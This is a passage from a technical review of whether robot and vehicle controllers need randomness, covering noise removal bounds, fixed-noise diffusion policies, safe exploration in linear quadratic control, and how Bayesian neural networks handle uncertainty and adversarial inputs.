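where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise in each component, $d$ is the number of components, and $L$ limits how fast the expected cost can change as the noise moves the controller. If the noise is in the actions, $d$ is the number of separate commands and $L$ depends on the length of the run. If it is in the weights, $d$ is the number of weights, which can be in the thousands or millions.

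Suppose a car has two commands, steering and throttle, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $L = 5$. Switching the noise off can change the expected cost by at most 0.71. If the expected cost must not exceed 10, an engineer can train the noisy controller to stay below 9.29, and the noise-free controller will then meet the limit.

Removing noise at run time can make a controller safer or less safe. In the lane-keeping example, noise only pushes the car away from the centre, so removing it helps. But suppose a small error in training gives a car a steady position 5 centimetres over the line. Noise that moves the car by a standard deviation of 20 centimetres would put it over the line about 60 per cent of the time, whereas without noise it would be over the line all the time.

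The bound can fail for this second car if the cost is 1 over the line and 0 elsewhere, and nothing else disturbs the car. Moving its steady position very slightly can then change the cost from 0 to 1, and no finite $L$ allows for such a jump. The paper assumes that $L$ exists, which is reasonable if the cost rises gradually with the distance over the line, or if random wind blurs the boundary, but the cost of a collision is often more like a sudden jump.

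A sure guarantee, by contrast, carries over whenever the mean is an action the noisy controller could have drawn. It may not be if the shield's safe set has a gap in the middle, as it does in front of an obstacle.

The paper also calculates how much more training data is needed when the noise is low enough to keep this gap small. Under its weakest assumptions about the learning problem, halving the permitted error multiplies the theoretical amount of training data by about 64 if the noise stays on after training and by about 256 if it is turned off. Under the strongest assumptions, the factors are 16 and 64. The paper says that such low noise may be impractical.

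Training with no noise in the controller looks even worse. The paper describes a method by Rozada and colleagues that learns a deterministic policy directly and relies on the plant's own randomness to expose it to new situations. Under the published bound for the data-driven version, halving the error requires 262,144 times as much data. These bounds are all worst-case, and real training can be much faster, but they suggest that noise can be very useful in training even if the finished controller never uses it.

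### Fixing the noise in a generative policy

Diffusion policies, and the closely related flow policies, have no mean that an engineer can simply read off. A flow policy draws a vector $w$ of random numbers and turns it into a short sequence of actions by following a learned velocity $\hat u$:

$$a = w + \int_{1}^{0} \hat u\big(s, a^{(\tau)}, \tau\big)\,d\tau$$

Here $a^{(\tau)}$ is the partly refined action, which starts as pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and is finished at $\tau = 0$. If computing the integral adds no noise, all the randomness is in $w$. The robot normally draws a new $w$ each time it needs more actions. An engineer can make the controller deterministic without retraining by using the same $w$ every time.

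Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, searched for a good fixed vector on 51 robot tasks. The best one they found beat fresh sampling on 46 tasks and at least matched it on 49. On real robot arms, success at picking up a cube rose from 80 to 98 per cent in 50 test runs, and at assembling a piston from 60 to 88 per cent in 25. The researchers chose each vector on one set of starting positions and tested it on another, so the gains are not just luck in the search.

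However, they chose the vectors by reward, sometimes from thousands of candidates. On a can-moving task, only 2.5 per cent of 200 random vectors beat fresh sampling, though on another task more than half did. One vector for the cube task succeeded in only 2 of 50 runs. The gain therefore comes from using test results to pick one good behaviour from the many the network has learned. Fixing the noise does not improve performance by itself, and a poorly chosen vector can make the controller fail on almost every run.

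The averaging argument for fixed rules explains part of the result. If the robot drew only one vector per run, some fixed vector would have to do at least as well as fresh sampling. With many draws per run, the argument shows only that each starting position has a good sequence of vectors. One vector, repeated at every step and from every start, is usually enough for these robots, but this is an empirical finding rather than a proven result.

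The experiments measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. A robot can knock over a glass while picking up the cube. The results also fall far short of what a safety case needs, because after 49 successes in 50 runs the true failure rate could still be about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Patil and colleagues also note that a fixed vector can only bring out behaviour the network is already capable of.

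Fixing the vector still makes the robot easier to test, as with any deterministic controller, and the variety remains useful during design. In a simulated picking task, 400 vectors had success rates from about 5 to nearly 100 per cent, and some were faster than others, so a designer could choose between speed and reliability without requiring the finished robot to draw at random.

*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) attributes the advantage of generative policies on standard imitation tasks to computing the action in several steps, with training that corrects the intermediate steps and adds a suitable amount of noise to them. It disputes the common explanation that noise helps by letting the policy represent several good ways of doing a task. A two-step policy built to test the paper's account used plain regression and essentially matched the flow policies. The noise seems to matter mostly as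 part of the training. However, these benchmarks measure task completion and provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Small errors that grow

Imitation learning also provides a theorem that limits what noise can do at run time. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie (2025) study a controller that learns only from recordings of an expert. They prove that on some problems, every smooth deterministic imitator makes run-time errors that exceed its errors on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This is true even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the plant is stable, so the effect of any one disturbance dies out quickly. Adding simple noise around a smooth mean does not help.

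An easier case than theirs, with an unstable plant, gives the idea. Let $e$ be the distance from the expert's path, and suppose that the plant is one of the following two, but the imitator does not know which:

$$e_{t+1} = 1.5\,e_t + u_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_{t+1} = -1.5\,e_t + u_t$$

The expert knows the plant and cancels any error at once, with $u = -1.5e$ in the first plant and $u = 1.5e$ in the second. But the expert never leaves the path, so the recordings from both plants are identical, with $e = 0$ and $u = 0$ throughout. A smooth imitator responds to a small error with roughly $u = ke$ for some number $k$. This multiplies the error at each step by $1.5 + k$ in the first plant and by $k - 1.5$ in the second. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.5 or more. In that plant, an error of one millimetre grows to more than three metres in 20 steps.

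If the imitator adds independent, zero-mean noise to $u$, the average error still follows the same equation and grows just as fast, with a growing spread around it. The noise carries no information about how to get back to the path.

The theorem does not rule out more complex controllers, including ones whose noise depends strongly on the state. In the example, the imitator could toss a coin at each step and play either $1.5e$ or $-1.5e$. Half the time this removes the error completely, and otherwise it triples it. To grow from a millimetre to more than a metre, the error has to triple seven times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128. With a smooth imitator with $k = 0$, the error is certain to exceed a metre after 18 steps. Acting at random therefore makes a memoryless controller much safer in this example. The average error still grows by half at every step, because the error becomes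 so large in the few unlucky runs, so an expected-cost guarantee would show no improvement over $k = 0$.

The theorem also does not apply to controllers with memory, and here a deterministic controller with memory does better than the one that flips a coin. It applies $-1.5e$ once and, if the error triples, switches to $1.5e$ from then on, so the error never exceeds three millimetres.

The theorem also makes an exception for expert data that is sufficiently spread out. If someone nudges the plant off its path while the expert is in control, the recording includes the expert's correction. In the example, a single nudge is enough to tell the two plants apart, and an imitator trained on that recording can then run without noise.

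## Whether safe exploration needs random actions

A controller that learns while it runs has no expert to copy, so it has to perturb its own actions, and do so safely. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. Because engineers usually explore by adding noise, safe exploration seems to be the one task that a deterministic controller cannot do.

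### What a fixed rule leaves unknown

Let $x$ again be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$$

where $a$ describes what happens to an error if nobody steers, $b$ is the car's response to steering, and $w$ is the wind. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is known. If the controller always steers by $u_t = -k\,x_t$, substitution gives

$$x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t + w_t$$

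The data therefore determine $a - bk$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. With $k = 0.5$, a car with $a = b = 1$ halves its error at each step, and so does a car with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$ on a road that slopes away from the centre. The wind doesn't help distinguish them, because the controller responds to every gust in the same proportion. A longer recording only makes the estimate of $a - bk$ more precise.

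The difference matters as soon as someone changes the rule. With $k = 1.5$, the first car overshoots the centre but still halves its error at each step. The second car multiplies its error by −1.5 at each step and soon leaves the road.

Any departure from the rule can distinguish the two cars. If the engineer sets $k$ to 0.6 for a while, the first car multiplies its errors by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. Two values of $k$ give two equations for two unknowns, and the procedure involves no randomness.

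### Noise that fades

The simplest remedy is to add a random amount $e_t$ to each command. The car's response to $e_t$ then gives $b$ on its own. After $n$ steps, the typical error in the estimate of $b$ is about

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{s\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the wind and $s$ that of the added noise. With crosswinds of 0.2 and added noise of 0.02, the error is still 0.1 after 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second. With added noise of 0.1 it is 0.02, but the car also wanders more.

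Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, work out the best compromise for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem with a linear plant and a cost that grows with the squares of the state and the command. They measure an algorithm by its regret, its total extra cost compared with the best linear controller chosen with knowledge of the plant.

Leaving out constants, noise of variance $s^2$ costs $\tau s^2$ over $\tau$ steps. It leaves a squared estimation error of about $1/(\tau s^2)$, which adds that much cost to each of the next $\tau$ steps, or $1/s^2$ in all. The sum

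$$\tau s^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

is smallest when $s^2 = 1/\sqrt\tau$. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm follows this schedule. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the algorithm re-estimates the plant between stages. With one state variable, a stage of 1,024 steps gets noise of variance 1/32, and a stage of about a million steps gets 1/1,024.

The regret over $T$ steps then grows as $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, for $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ commands. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm, random or not, can improve on this rate across all plants. They argue that a controller that follows the best rule for one plant too closely cannot distinguish that plant from similar ones, so it has to depart from that rule, though not necessarily at random. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) relates this conflict between controlling a plant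 and learning about it to an observation Polderman made in 1986.

The extra regret comes from the difficulty of telling the effects of $a$ and $b$ apart. An engineer who already knows $b$ can calculate $a$ from ordinary driving by adding $bk$ to the observed multiplier. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) proves that regret can then grow as slowly as $\log^2 T$. The same rate is possible if the engineer knows $a$ instead, provided that the best controller steers strongly enough. If $k$ is close to zero, the controller barely steers, so ordinary driving reveals little about $b$.

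These results are about cost, not safety. The problem has no forbidden states. If it did, Gaussian noise would make it impossible to guarantee with certainty that the system never enters them.

### Planned signals

An engineer can also design the test signal. The signal's effect depends on the plant. In a slow plant with $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$, a steady push of size 1 moves the state to 10, so the squared state is 100. Random pushes with the same average energy mostly cancel, and the squared state averages only 5.3. The precision of an estimate of $a$ depends on the squared state, so the steady push is about 19 times as informative.

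Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, turn this into an algorithm, with slow sine waves in place of the steady push. It starts with 100 steps of noise, estimates the plant, computes the most informative combination of sine waves for that estimate, and repeats, with each stage three times as long as the last. For plants where $b$ is known, they prove that the algorithm reaches the best possible rate, up to constant factors, as the required confidence rises. Gaussian noise cannot reach that rate however carefully the engineer tunes it, and in one family of plants with $d$ state variables it needs about $d$ times as many steps.

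Their algorithm puts half of its later energy into noise to make the proof work. In simulations, it learned best when all of that energy went into the sine waves, and they conclude that "noise is not needed in practice to effectively learn". Having to estimate $b$ as well barely affected the results.

A planned signal doesn't always do better than random noise, however. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study how to pick the true plant from a list of candidates. In one of their examples, Gaussian noise is as good as any signal. They then add $d$ inputs unrelated to the unknown part of the plant. Noise spreads its energy over all the inputs, so it may need up to $d+1$ times as many steps as a signal aimed at the one that matters. Engineers have to check for each plant whether needing fewer steps justifies the extra computation.

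*Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) derives limits that apply to every signal with an average of zero, whether random or planned, and gives an algorithm that matches them. Its analysis assumes that the engineer can reset the plant's state, which is impossible for a car in traffic.

### Trying the most uncertain safe option

For nonlinear plants, a common approach is to keep a list of options proved safe and try the one whose outcome is most uncertain. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for controller settings. It picks the most uncertain setting among those that might perform best or enlarge the safe list. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 method applies a similar idea with stability as the safety condition.

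As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, extend the approach to larger controllers. Their algorithm learns a model of the plant that gives, for every state and action, a prediction and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$. Let $M_n$ be the set of plants that the data have not ruled out. A policy belongs to the safe set $S_n$ if its expected cost is proved to stay within the budget for all of them. The next policy to run is

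$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in S_n}\ \max_{f \in M_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma_{n-1}(x_t, \pi(x_t))\|\Big]$$

Both the policies and the rule for choosing among them are deterministic. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that at least one safe policy is known at the start. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length.

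On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm broke no safety rule while learning, but it ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods. On a harder task, it learned a better model than a controller that acted uniformly at random. This result is stronger evidence against undirected exploration than against randomness, because no version of the algorithm chose at random among the safe policies. For tasks with camera input, the researchers replaced the exact safe set with an approximation and allowed 200,000 steps of data collection before safety counted.

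*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* explores only when the policy with the highest expected reward would not be informative enough. It randomly samples plausible models of the plant and requires the policy to meet its budget on all of them, but the policy that runs is deterministic. The proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, though the researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice.

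### Making room for the test signal

Whatever signal the engineer chooses, the safety proof has to allow for it. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, add bounded noise to the commands of a safe controller and treat it as extra wind. If the wind is at most $\sigma_w$ and the test signal at most $\sigma_e$, they design the controller for disturbances of up to

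$$\sigma_w + |b|\,\sigma_e$$

One of their simulations has a moving object whose speed follows $v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t + w_t$. The speed $v_t$ must stay within ±8 and the command $u_t$ within ±4. The disturbance $w_t$ is at most 0.1, and the test signal $e_t$ is at most 0.5. Suppose the controller uses the rule $u_t = -0.5\,v_t + e_t$. If we consider only the speed, the limits tighten as follows.

| | No test signal | Test signal up to 0.5 |
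|---|---|---|
| Largest total disturbance | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Command left for the rule itself | 4 | 3.5 |
| Safe starting speeds | −8 to 8 | −7 to 7 |
| Long-run limit on speed | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The guarantee also has to hold before anyone knows the plant exactly. Dean and colleagues allow errors of up to 0.1 in the initial estimates. If $a$ and $b$ are between 0.9 and 1.1, the rule multiplies the speed by at most 0.65. From a speed of 7, the next speed is at most $0.65 \times 7 + 1.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 5.2$, so the object stays within its limits. If the signal is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability and the disturbance is uniform, 100 steps reduce the typical error in $b$ to about 0.012.

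The amount of tightening depends on the signal's largest value, while learning depends on its variance. The coin toss has three times the variance of uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is three times as informative for the same loss of margin.

A planned signal can use less margin because the proof can use the signal's actual values instead of the worst case at every step. If the signal repeats the pattern 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, the speed it causes settles into a cycle that peaks at 0.6. Disturbances add at most 0.2, so the long-run limit is 0.8 instead of 1.2. The pattern is still about 80 per cent as informative as the coin toss.

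A badly planned signal can be nearly useless. If it switches between 0.5 and −0.5 at every step, the speed soon alternates too, and the total command is always about −2 times the speed. Apart from the little information that the disturbances add, the data then determine only $a - 2b$, so $a$ and $b$ still cannot be estimated separately.

A similar approach works when the controller explores by changing its own parameters. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps each main policy a minimum distance inside its constraints and limits the size of each trial change so that at least half of that distance remains. With high probability, every trial policy is then safe. Drawing weights from a box certified in advance also leaves room for exploration.

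### When the safety limits do the exploring

Safety limits can make a separate test signal unnecessary. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a plant with one state variable whose expected next state must stay within fixed bounds. Their controller follows $u = -kx$ unless this would break a bound, in which case it gives the command that puts the expected next state on that bound.

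Suppose the bound for the car in its lane is 0.3 metres and the controller assumes $a = b = 1$. At 0.4 metres from the centre, the controller steers by −0.2, and both earlier cars are expected to move to 0.2. At 0.8 metres, the ordinary rule would steer by −0.4 and take the car to 0.4, beyond the bound, so the controller steers by −0.5 instead. The first car is now expected to move to 0.3 and the second to 0.2, so the deterministic safety correction makes it possible to tell them apart.

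If the plant's noise is large enough to trigger such corrections regularly, Schiffer and Janson prove that the estimates of $a$ and $b$ keep improving without added noise. Their algorithm uses a random signal only during a warm-up of about $\sqrt T$ steps, or 1,000 steps in a run of a million. If the noise is small, corrections are rare, but the warm-up estimate is good enough. In both cases the regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the same rate as without safety limits.

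For plants with several state variables, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, also reach $\sqrt T$ regret, but with a weaker guarantee that each constraint holds with at least a stated probability at each step, because the wind in their model is Gaussian. Their controller adds Gaussian noise to its actions. The best earlier result they cite for constraints that always hold has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. It is not known whether random actions are needed to close this gap.

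### Variation or randomness

None of these results shows that exploration needs fresh random draws. Exploration needs commands that don't follow from the state by one fixed linear rule, and a schedule, a change of gain or a safety correction can provide them. Random noise is popular because it takes no planning and works reasonably well on plants the engineer knows little about, whereas finding Wagenmaker and Jamieson's best sine waves requires solving a problem that no efficient method is guaranteed to solve.

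Noise is also unlikely to match the rhythm of another disturbance by accident. If a test signal has the same rhythm as the bumps from a bridge's joints, the car may attribute the effects of the bumps to its own steering. But a list of random numbers drawn in advance works equally well, as it did for the patrol robot's schedule, and here the list doesn't have to be secret. The engineer can check the list against the safety limits before the car uses it, and the controller that plays it back is deterministic if it includes a clock.

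### Plants that change after deployment

If the plant stays the same, exploration can stop once the estimates are good enough for the proof. But tyres wear and loads change, which makes old data misleading. ActSafe's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because its algorithm rules out some plants permanently, and a car with worn tyres may be one of them.

A car that keeps the same steering rule may not need to explore even then. Its stability depends on $a - bk$, which it can monitor from ordinary driving. If it has to adapt its rule, it also needs to know $b$, and the test signal can no longer fade to zero. Suppose $b$ drifts randomly by about 0.001 per step. Without a test signal, the error in the car's estimate of $b$ reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. With crosswinds of 0.2, a permanent signal of size 0.05 can hold the error at about 0.06.

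A fixed rule can also depend on a value that ordinary driving never tests. The braking-distance certificate assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If worn brakes achieve only 6, the distance needed at a closing speed of 20 metres per second rises from 25 to 33 metres, and months of gentle braking may not reveal the change. To detect it, the car would have to brake hard from time to time. This test is safest when the road is empty, and a deterministic rule can trigger it then.

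## Whether uncertainty over network weights makes a controller cautious

A car whose brakes may have worn should leave longer gaps until it has tested them. Bayesian neural networks seem useful for this kind of caution in general, because the distribution over their weights, called the posterior, should be wide wherever the training data don't determine the right behaviour. The posterior only describes the uncertainty, though, and the controller's method of turning it into an action determines whether the car slows down.

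### An obstacle in the middle of the road

Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of the road, and networks sampled from half of the weight distribution steer left while those from the other half steer right. The car will reach the obstacle in ten steps. Each step of steering moves it 0.3 metres sideways, and it must be at least 1.5 metres to one side to get past.

| How the controller uses the weights | What the car does | Runs that hit the obstacle |
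|---|---|---|
| Draws once and keeps the draw | Swerves to one side | 0% |
| Draws again at every step | Dithers | 89% |
| Averages the steering of all draws | Drives straight on | 100% |
| Brakes when the draws disagree | Stops | 0%, if it brakes in time |

The 89 per cent figure assumes that the weights stay evenly split. In practice, a car that has drifted left may detect more room there, which would end the dithering sooner.

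Michelmore and colleagues point out that a controller that minimises its expected squared error will aim straight at the obstacle, because it averages the possible steering angles. Their own controller avoids this by taking the most likely angle.

Keeping a single draw gets the car past this obstacle but doesn't make it cautious. If a lorry blocks one side and half of the possible sets of weights steer towards it, the car crashes half the time. Only the braking rule is safe in both cases, and it doesn't need randomness at run time. An engineer can draw 200 sets of weights before deployment and have the car brake whenever fewer than 60 per cent of them steer to the same side.

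With too few draws, the rule can fail to detect the danger. Twenty draws from an even split will put 12 or more on one side about half the time, in which case the car will not brake. With 200 draws, a split this uneven occurs less than 1 per cent of the time. A car that takes 20 fresh draws at each of ten steps does about as well, since it also uses 200 draws in all. Fresh draws spread the computation over time, but by the last few steps it may be too late to brake.

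A controller can also brake without counting votes if it averages the consequences of each action instead of the actions themselves. Suppose a crash has a loss of 100 and braking has a loss of 5. If each side is blocked according to half of the weights, swerving either way has an expected loss of 50, so the controller brakes.

Disagreement between weights is not the only reason for a split. A standard formula divides the total uncertainty about an action $a$ in state $x$ into two parts:

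$$\mathcal H\big(\mathbb E_w[\pi(a \mid x,w)]\big) = \mathbb E_w\big[\mathcal H(\pi(a \mid x,w))\big] + I(a;w)$$

The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, is what remains when the weights are known. The last term, epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the weights. If half of the possible sets of weights always steer left and the other half always steer right, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But if half of the drivers in the training data swerved left and half swerved right, then with enough data every set of weights gives each side a probability of 50 per cent, and the epistemic term is zero. A controller that averages the steering angles still hits the obstacle, and a rule that watches only for disagreement between sets of weights is never triggered.

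### A penalty for doubt

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built the cost of doubt into the planner of a small drone and a model car. Their network takes a camera image and a planned movement and predicts whether the vehicle will hit something. To measure its uncertainty, they trained several copies on different resamples of the data and ran each copy with random neurons switched off, a technique known as dropout. If the score has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over all these versions, the planner uses the collision probability

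$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + \lambda s)}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the doubt counts. A mean score of −3 gives a probability of 4.7 per cent. With $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, it rises to 27 per cent.

The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed, so doubt raises the penalty on fast movements. Suppose it minimises $(1.6 - v)^2 + 10\,\tilde P v^2$, where 1.6 metres per second is the target speed. The best speed is $1.6/(1 + 10\tilde P)$, which is about 1.1 metres per second without the penalty for doubt and 0.4 with it.

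In simulation, the penalty reduced the speed of the drone's crashes during training. To test whether any penalty on speed would do the same, Kahn and colleagues replaced $\lambda s$ with constants. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and its task performance worse, while 100 made it much safer but greatly reduced its performance. The benefit therefore depended on where the drone slowed down.

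The results on real vehicles were less clear. The drone crashed less often but took longer to approach its target speed. The model car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, but this figure comes from only two training experiments per setting. With or without the penalty, the trained car completed almost 70 per cent of its runs without a collision.

The planner always takes the best-scoring movement on a fixed list. Its only randomness comes from the dropout masks, which an engineer could choose in advance.

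### Handing over control

A controller can also respond to uncertainty by handing over control. In DAgger, a method of imitation learning, an expert and a novice network share control during training, and the network learns from what the expert would have done in each state. The original version chooses at random which of them acts. The novice's chance of acting grows from round to round but does not depend on how dangerous the current state is.

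*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaced the coin flip with a fixed rule. The novice is an ensemble of separately trained networks, and its action is the average of theirs. It may act only if the variance between the networks' actions is below a threshold and the average is close enough to the expert's action.

They compared these two conditions on a simulated pendulum, where each let the novice act in the same share of states. The variance condition let it act near states that the expert had already labelled. The closeness condition also let it act in scattered states where it agreed with the expert by chance, and some of these were dangerous. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition trained a better novice for the same loss in the pair's joint score. That task had no defined failures, so the result concerns performance more than safety.

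The variance condition assumes that unfamiliar states are risky and familiar ones are not. As Menda and colleagues acknowledge, this fails if the expert regularly has to pass close to danger, as when a drone flies through a narrow doorway. After enough recordings, the networks' outputs will vary little at the doorway, but the drone will still have little room for error there.

Michelmore and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that caution comes from the decision rule and not from the posterior. Their simulated car starts 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. At each step, the system measures its confidence as the share of weight draws that give nearly the chosen steering angle. If this share falls below 0.7, the car slows and alerts the driver, and if it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and asks the driver to take over.

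In unfamiliar conditions, this rule raised the estimated probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of error of 0.05. Without the rule, the car crashed in essentially every run, even though its network was also Bayesian. In familiar conditions, the rule never stopped the car. But the researchers chose the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so the test doesn't show how well the rule would handle a hazard that nobody had simulated.

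*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory. Fifteen networks each propose an action and the arm follows the average. If the variance stays unusually high in more than two of the action's seven components, a deterministic backup program takes over. The thresholds come from the variance in successful runs. The paper reports more successes and fewer safety violations than with a single network, but some of this gain may come from the backup program, which can complete the task itself.

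Responding only after the variance has stayed high for some time prevents false alarms but delays the response. If the gap ahead of a car is shrinking at 20 metres per second, it shrinks by 10 metres during a half-second delay and by another 25 metres while the car brakes. A delay that suits a slow robot arm may therefore be too long on a road.

### A Bayesian model of the plant

The uncertain weights can be in the model of the plant instead of in the controller. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) take their earlier method for proving bounds with such a model and extend it to choose the actions as well. The resulting controller is deterministic, and they note that deterministic controllers are optimal for this problem.

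The method divides the states into small regions and works backwards from the last step. Let $K_{k+1}(x')$ be the guaranteed probability of safely reaching the goal from state $x'$ at step $k+1$. For each region $q$ and each of 100 candidate actions $u$, the method draws $n = 250$ sets of model weights. For each set, it computes a box $X_i(q,u)$ that contains the possible next states, with a limit on the noise. It then chooses

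$$u^* = \arg\max_u\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in X_i(q,u)} K_{k+1}(x')$$

If the draws give different predictions of where an action leads, some of the boxes may land near an obstacle, where $K$ is low, and the action then gets a poor score. The controller is cautious because it averages over these consequences. All the sampling is done before deployment, and the finished controller can be a table with one action for each region and step.

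Wicker and colleagues tested this on a simulated puck that has to reach a goal among obstacles. They compared the chosen actions with those of an ordinary controller trained on the same model.

| Obstacle layout | Controller | Successful simulated runs | Average guaranteed probability | States with some guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Trained | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One obstacle | Chosen for the guarantee | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
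| Three obstacles | Trained | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three obstacles | Chosen for the guarantee | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag | Trained | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag | Chosen for the guarantee | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

The puck has only four state variables, but choosing the actions took about eight hours on 90 processor cores.

The guarantee is about the learned model, so its reliability depends on the posterior. On the layout with one obstacle, Wicker and colleagues also learned the model with an approximation that needs less computation and showed 5 to 10 times less uncertainty. The average guarantee for the trained controller rose from 0.21 to 0.40, while its success rate in simulation rose only from 79 to 83 per cent. A higher guarantee can therefore be a sign of an overconfident model.

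The model also redraws its weights at every step, so it treats a fixed unknown as noise. Suppose a fault pushes the puck 0.1 units per step in the same direction, either left or right, and the controller doesn't correct for it. After 50 steps the puck is 5 units off course. In a model that redraws the direction at every step, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical error is only 0.7 units.

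### Whether the uncertainty is right

No practical method computes the exact posterior over a neural network's weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which researchers often treat as the gold standard, draws samples whose distribution approaches this posterior given enough computation, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less computation and usually fits a separate bell curve to each weight. Dropout and ensembles are other common substitutes.

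All of these substitutes can underestimate uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the members of an ensemble often learn similar functions, and that variational inference with independent weights can be overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. Kahn and colleagues warn that dropout underestimates uncertainty too. If every network in an ensemble has learned to follow dark lines on the road, they may all follow a strip of fresh tar off the road, without any disagreement to trigger the brakes.

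A more accurate approximation of the posterior over weights doesn't necessarily make a controller drive better. Michelmore and colleagues trained three Bayesian networks only at noon in clear weather, then tested them at a simulated roundabout in various weathers. The estimated probability of safety was 0.91 with variational inference, 0.77 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.58 with dropout. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is generally the most accurate of the three methods. Dropout had a perfect score in the training weather but failed badly in the rain. In this test, an accurate posterior did not make the car safer by itself, though it may still be useful for a warning system.

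Even a reasonable estimate can fail if the threshold doesn't suit the controller. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a method that penalises a learner for entering states where a fixed ensemble disagrees. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the penalty rarely applied.

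### The dispute over adversarial inputs

Some researchers have claimed that Bayesian networks naturally resist adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to make a network fail. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this claim for an idealised case. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Fully trained networks agree on that slice but can differ outside it, and an attack pushes the image off it.

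Suppose $x$ is the distance off the slice and two equally likely networks give scores of $5x$ and $-5x$. Their average is zero for every $x$, so an attacker looking for the direction in which the average changes fastest finds none. Carbone and colleagues prove that the average slope of the loss (the measure of error) cancels to zero in this way when the data are unlimited, the networks are sufficiently large and fully trained, and the prior favours none of the networks that fit the data.

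This protection comes from averaging, so a controller that acts on a single draw lacks it. In the example, pushing $x$ to 1 gives a large error whichever network the controller draws. Carbone and colleagues found that the slopes of individual sampled networks were far from zero, while the average over about 100 draws was close to zero. An engineer can fix those draws in advance, as with the noisy copies in policy smoothing.

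The theorem also covers only the slope at the data points. The average squared error of the two networks, $25x^2$, has zero slope at $x = 0$ but grows quickly away from that point, so an attacker who starts with a small random step can still find a way to increase the error.

Carbone and colleagues reported that their networks withstood attacks on images of handwritten digits. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code, corrected the errors they found and repeated the tests. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the networks classified correctly.

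| Posterior and attack | Carbone and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one step | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, repeated steps | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference, one step | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Variational inference, repeated steps | 93.8 | 0.07 |

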